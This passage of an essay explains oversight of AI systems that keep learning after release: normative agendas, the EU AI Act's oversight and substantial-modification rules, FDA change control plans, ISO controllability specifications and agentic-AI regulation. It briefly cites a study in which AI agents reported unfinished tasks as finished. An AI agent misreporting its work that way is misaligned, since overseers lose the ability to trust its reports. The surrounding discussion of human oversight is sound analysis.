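Baum and colleagues build on a similar reply. Their AI secretary handles dozens of messages an hour. If the professor approves each one, the secretary is of little use to her, and if she reviews the overall pattern at the end of the month, the students have already gone unsupervised. They propose that she also exercise what they call anticipatory oversight, before the agent acts. She writes down a "normative agenda" and revises it whenever the agent's record shows that something is missing.

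An agenda has four kinds of content. For the arrivals system, it might look like this:

| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Land every flight safely, then keep delays short |
| Limits on authority | May propose speeds and landing orders, but may not close a runway |
| Considerations to weigh | Medical need, fuel, a fair spread of delay between airlines |
| Conditions for calling a human | Unfamiliar weather, low confidence, one airline's average delay rising to twice the others' |

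In the last row, ordinary supervision returns, but only when the agreed conditions arise. After each period of work, the staff compare what the system did with the agenda. They may find that they cared about something they never wrote down, as the professor would when she saw the list of rejected students.

The software must meet three requirements under this scheme. It must let people express reasons with exceptions, not only flat rules. It must keep a record of the agent's actions that people can compare with the agenda and that is short enough to read in full. It must also apply revisions reliably and soon. A network that needs complete retraining for each revision doesn't meet this last requirement.

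An agenda also gives people a fixed standard to measure a learning system against, as long as the system doesn't edit it. Even then, the system's interpretation of the wording could drift. It might apply "a fair spread of delay" differently in June than in March, which is a reason to attach figures to such phrases wherever staff can agree on them.

Baum and colleagues hold that the person who sets the agenda must answer for any harm that her role required her to guard against, even if she did everything right. Answering for harm means giving an explanation and justification, but not necessarily taking the blame. If the software failed to follow a sound agenda, its provider must answer too. This closes Matthias's gap in one sense, since somebody always owes the victim an account, but it doesn't settle who pays compensation.

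They concede that an agenda, a log and a schedule of reviews can produce paperwork that looks like control but changes nothing. The scheme also needs a person with enough time to do the reviews. They do not extend it to groups of agents that negotiate with one another. They also do not claim that anyone can carry it out properly today, and they cite a study in which AI agents reported unfinished tasks as finished. They conclude that if high-risk agents can't meet the three demands, people should postpone using them until the agents can.

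### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 allows AI systems to learn after release but doesn't require it. Its definition of an AI system, reprinted in Springlex's *Article 3 Definitions* (2024), covers systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, education and law enforcement, and those that serve as safety components of certain regulated products.

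Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation of July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act applies to the arrivals desk mainly through aviation law, because the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components.

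Article 13 of the Act requires the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market, to make the system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output. The instructions must also list any changes to the system that the provider decided in advance. Under Article 14, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises it, the people overseeing the system should be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, decide not to use it, override it, and stop it safely.

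The overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The provider must enable all this "as appropriate and proportionate", according to the text reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. But people can be aware of a bias and still not overcome it. In the experiment with used-car prices, people with the fullest display accepted more of the wrong advice, and nothing suggests that a warning would have helped them. Laux and Ruschemeier also point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for reducing the bias unequally between the provider and the organisation using the system. Only the airport, as the organisation using the system, can make a shift at the arrivals desk less busy.

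Article 15 has a rule specifically for systems that keep learning. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operations. An invented example shows how such a feedback loop works. Suppose an airline's flights are 4 minutes late on average through its own fault. Each month, the arrivals system holds them back for half of the lateness it recorded the month before, and then learns from the new total:

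recorded lateness next month = 4 + ½ × recorded lateness this month

The airline's recorded lateness rises from 4 minutes to 6, then 7, then 7.5, and approaches 8. That is twice the airline's real lateness, because the system itself causes half of the recorded delay. If the system held flights back for the full recorded lateness, the figure would grow by 4 minutes every month without limit. Developers who anticipate this loop can break it by recording separately the delay that the system causes.

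### Approval for changes that have not happened yet

A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. A later change that affects its compliance or intended purpose can count as a "substantial modification". The modified system is then legally a new system and needs a new assessment. Applied strictly, this would make self-learning impossible, because a system that changed daily would need a new assessment every day.

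The Act therefore makes an exception for changes that come from continued learning. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, these do not count as substantial if the provider determined them beforehand and had them assessed at the start. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank CERRE, adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. Companies including Apple and Microsoft supported CERRE's work on the subject.

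CERRE illustrates the boundary with a retailer that uses an AI system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using the system to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, the modification is probably substantial. It is less clear whether periodically retraining the system on the last twelve months of applications is a substantial modification. The data are the same kind as before, but the system's accuracy may change for some demographic groups relative to others. Whether that makes the modification substantial depends partly on what the first assessment anticipated, so a provider has a reason to describe the expected changes broadly.

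The United States has a similar arrangement for medical devices, the predetermined change control plan. Congress wrote it into law in December 2022, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its final guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

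An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. The software guides people without ultrasound training in moving the probe to get a usable picture of the heart. In one study, eight nurses used it to scan 240 patients, and in almost 99% of cases cardiologists could judge the size of the heart's main pumping chamber from the pictures. The FDA's rule for this type of device requires a protocol that states how large a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness and sets out the tests and pass marks for smaller changes. The manufacturer updates the software, so this isn't self-learning in the full sense, but FDA guidance also provides for updates that software makes automatically.

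### What affected people can find out

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk system in a decision that seriously affects them. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers most uses on the Act's high-risk list, but those uses will count as high-risk only from December 2027, so the right probably has little practical effect before then.

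An older right comes from EU data protection law. A mobile phone company refused a woman in Austria a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had rated her a poor risk. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a mathematical formula alone would not be enough. The court suggested telling her how far different data would have changed the result. A bank can check this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual, by running the application again with the different data.

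Neither right was written for systems that keep learning. If the company has updated the credit model every night since the refusal, it can give a faithful answer only if it kept the version that made the decision, or a sufficient record of it. An airline at the arrivals desk probably could not use either right, because air traffic is not on the Act's list and data protection law protects individuals, not companies.

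### Control as a principle and as a specification

China's published principles give controllability a more prominent place. The governance principles that a national expert committee issued in 2019 call for AI systems to keep becoming more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable. The same committee's 2021 ethical norms add that people should be free to refuse an AI service, and to leave an interaction with an AI or stop the system at any time. A safety framework of September 2025 made preventing loss of control one of its principles. China regulates some AI services in detail through other rules, but these documents state aims and don't specify how a developer should show that a system is still controllable after months of learning.

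ISO/IEC's technical specification on controllability, TS 8200, is closer to something an engineer could use, although following it is voluntary. It covers whether people can observe a system's state and change it, and how control passes from the system to a person, including the time and other resources the transfer takes and how to handle uncertainty during it. At the arrivals desk, for example, if a controller needs 40 seconds to get a clear picture of the traffic, an aircraft flying at 180 knots covers two nautical miles before she can act, so the system has to leave her at least that much room when it hands over.

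Learning complicates this in two ways. The system may reach states that nobody listed when engineers verified it. And as it improves, the controller takes over less often, so her 40 seconds may become 60. The handover would then differ from the one engineers tested, even without a software fault.

### Whether the approach can work for a general system

Under both the European exception and the American plans, the regulator approves a range of versions rather than one frozen version. The range is defined by the kinds of change allowed, the tests each version must pass, and the use that must stay the same. This approach is the legal counterpart of the technical gates that test each update before a system stores it.

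Suppose a plan allows each update to be up to one percentage point less accurate than the version before it. A system that starts at 95% could fall to 85% after ten permitted updates. If the plan instead compares each update with the version that the regulator originally approved, a second one-point loss would exceed the limit. A regulator who approves a range therefore has to specify the baseline it is measured from.

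An approved range for each system may also miss how systems affect each other. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery and another, on the ward, uses that rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm. An update allowed under the first system's plan makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system is unchanged and still tuned to the old ratings, so it may now perform worse. Patients may therefore be less safe even though both systems are within their approved ranges.

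The approach is even harder to apply to a general system, because it starts from a known use. CERRE notes that general-purpose systems usually have no initial assessment to compare a change with. A company that builds a recruiting tool on a general model clearly takes on the duties of a high-risk provider. It is less clear which duties apply when personnel staff use their ordinary AI office assistant to compare applicants. An agent with access to the company's files might even start comparing applicants without anyone having chosen to use it for that.

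Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a study with funding from Microsoft, that the problem extends well beyond the AI Act. Regulation generally assumes that the people in charge can foresee and control the risks of what they do. With autonomous agents, the developer has much of the relevant knowledge but doesn't know how customers will use the model, and the customers don't know its weaknesses. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, add that pre-release tests become less informative as systems later gain abilities through tools, extra computing or continued learning. They want regulators also to examine the systems built on a model, the companies behind them and what happens in use, rather than rely mostly on tests of the model.

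One solution is to specify what a system may do and leave open what it may learn. The arrivals system, for example, may not issue a landing order that fails the fixed spacing test, whatever it has learned. A regulator could approve that limit without predicting what the system will learn. This approach works where a fixed test can detect the harm, but it would not stop a system from giving subtly bad medical advice, which no short program can detect.

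The other way is to approve each job separately, with one range of permitted changes for the arrivals desk and another for the hospital. I expect the law will settle on this, because regulators already know how to do it. But they would be approving a collection of narrow uses. A system is general because it can take up a job that nobody planned for, and under this arrangement it would need permission to do so.

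Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed controlling the pace of change as well as its content. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called for a law requiring leading AI developers to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The law would also require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause. One advantage of a waiting period over an approved range is that it gives people time to find out what the new model might do, so nobody has to list this in advance.

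David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, usually by making it harder for newcomers to compete. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic is one of the few companies that could easily afford the assessments. But the wait would apply to companies with a much stronger model, currently Anthropic and its largest rivals. A more practical worry is that 90 days may be too short, since some faults appear only after months of use. The waiting period would also apply to models that help build their successors, so it would not slow down an arrivals system already in use and still learning.
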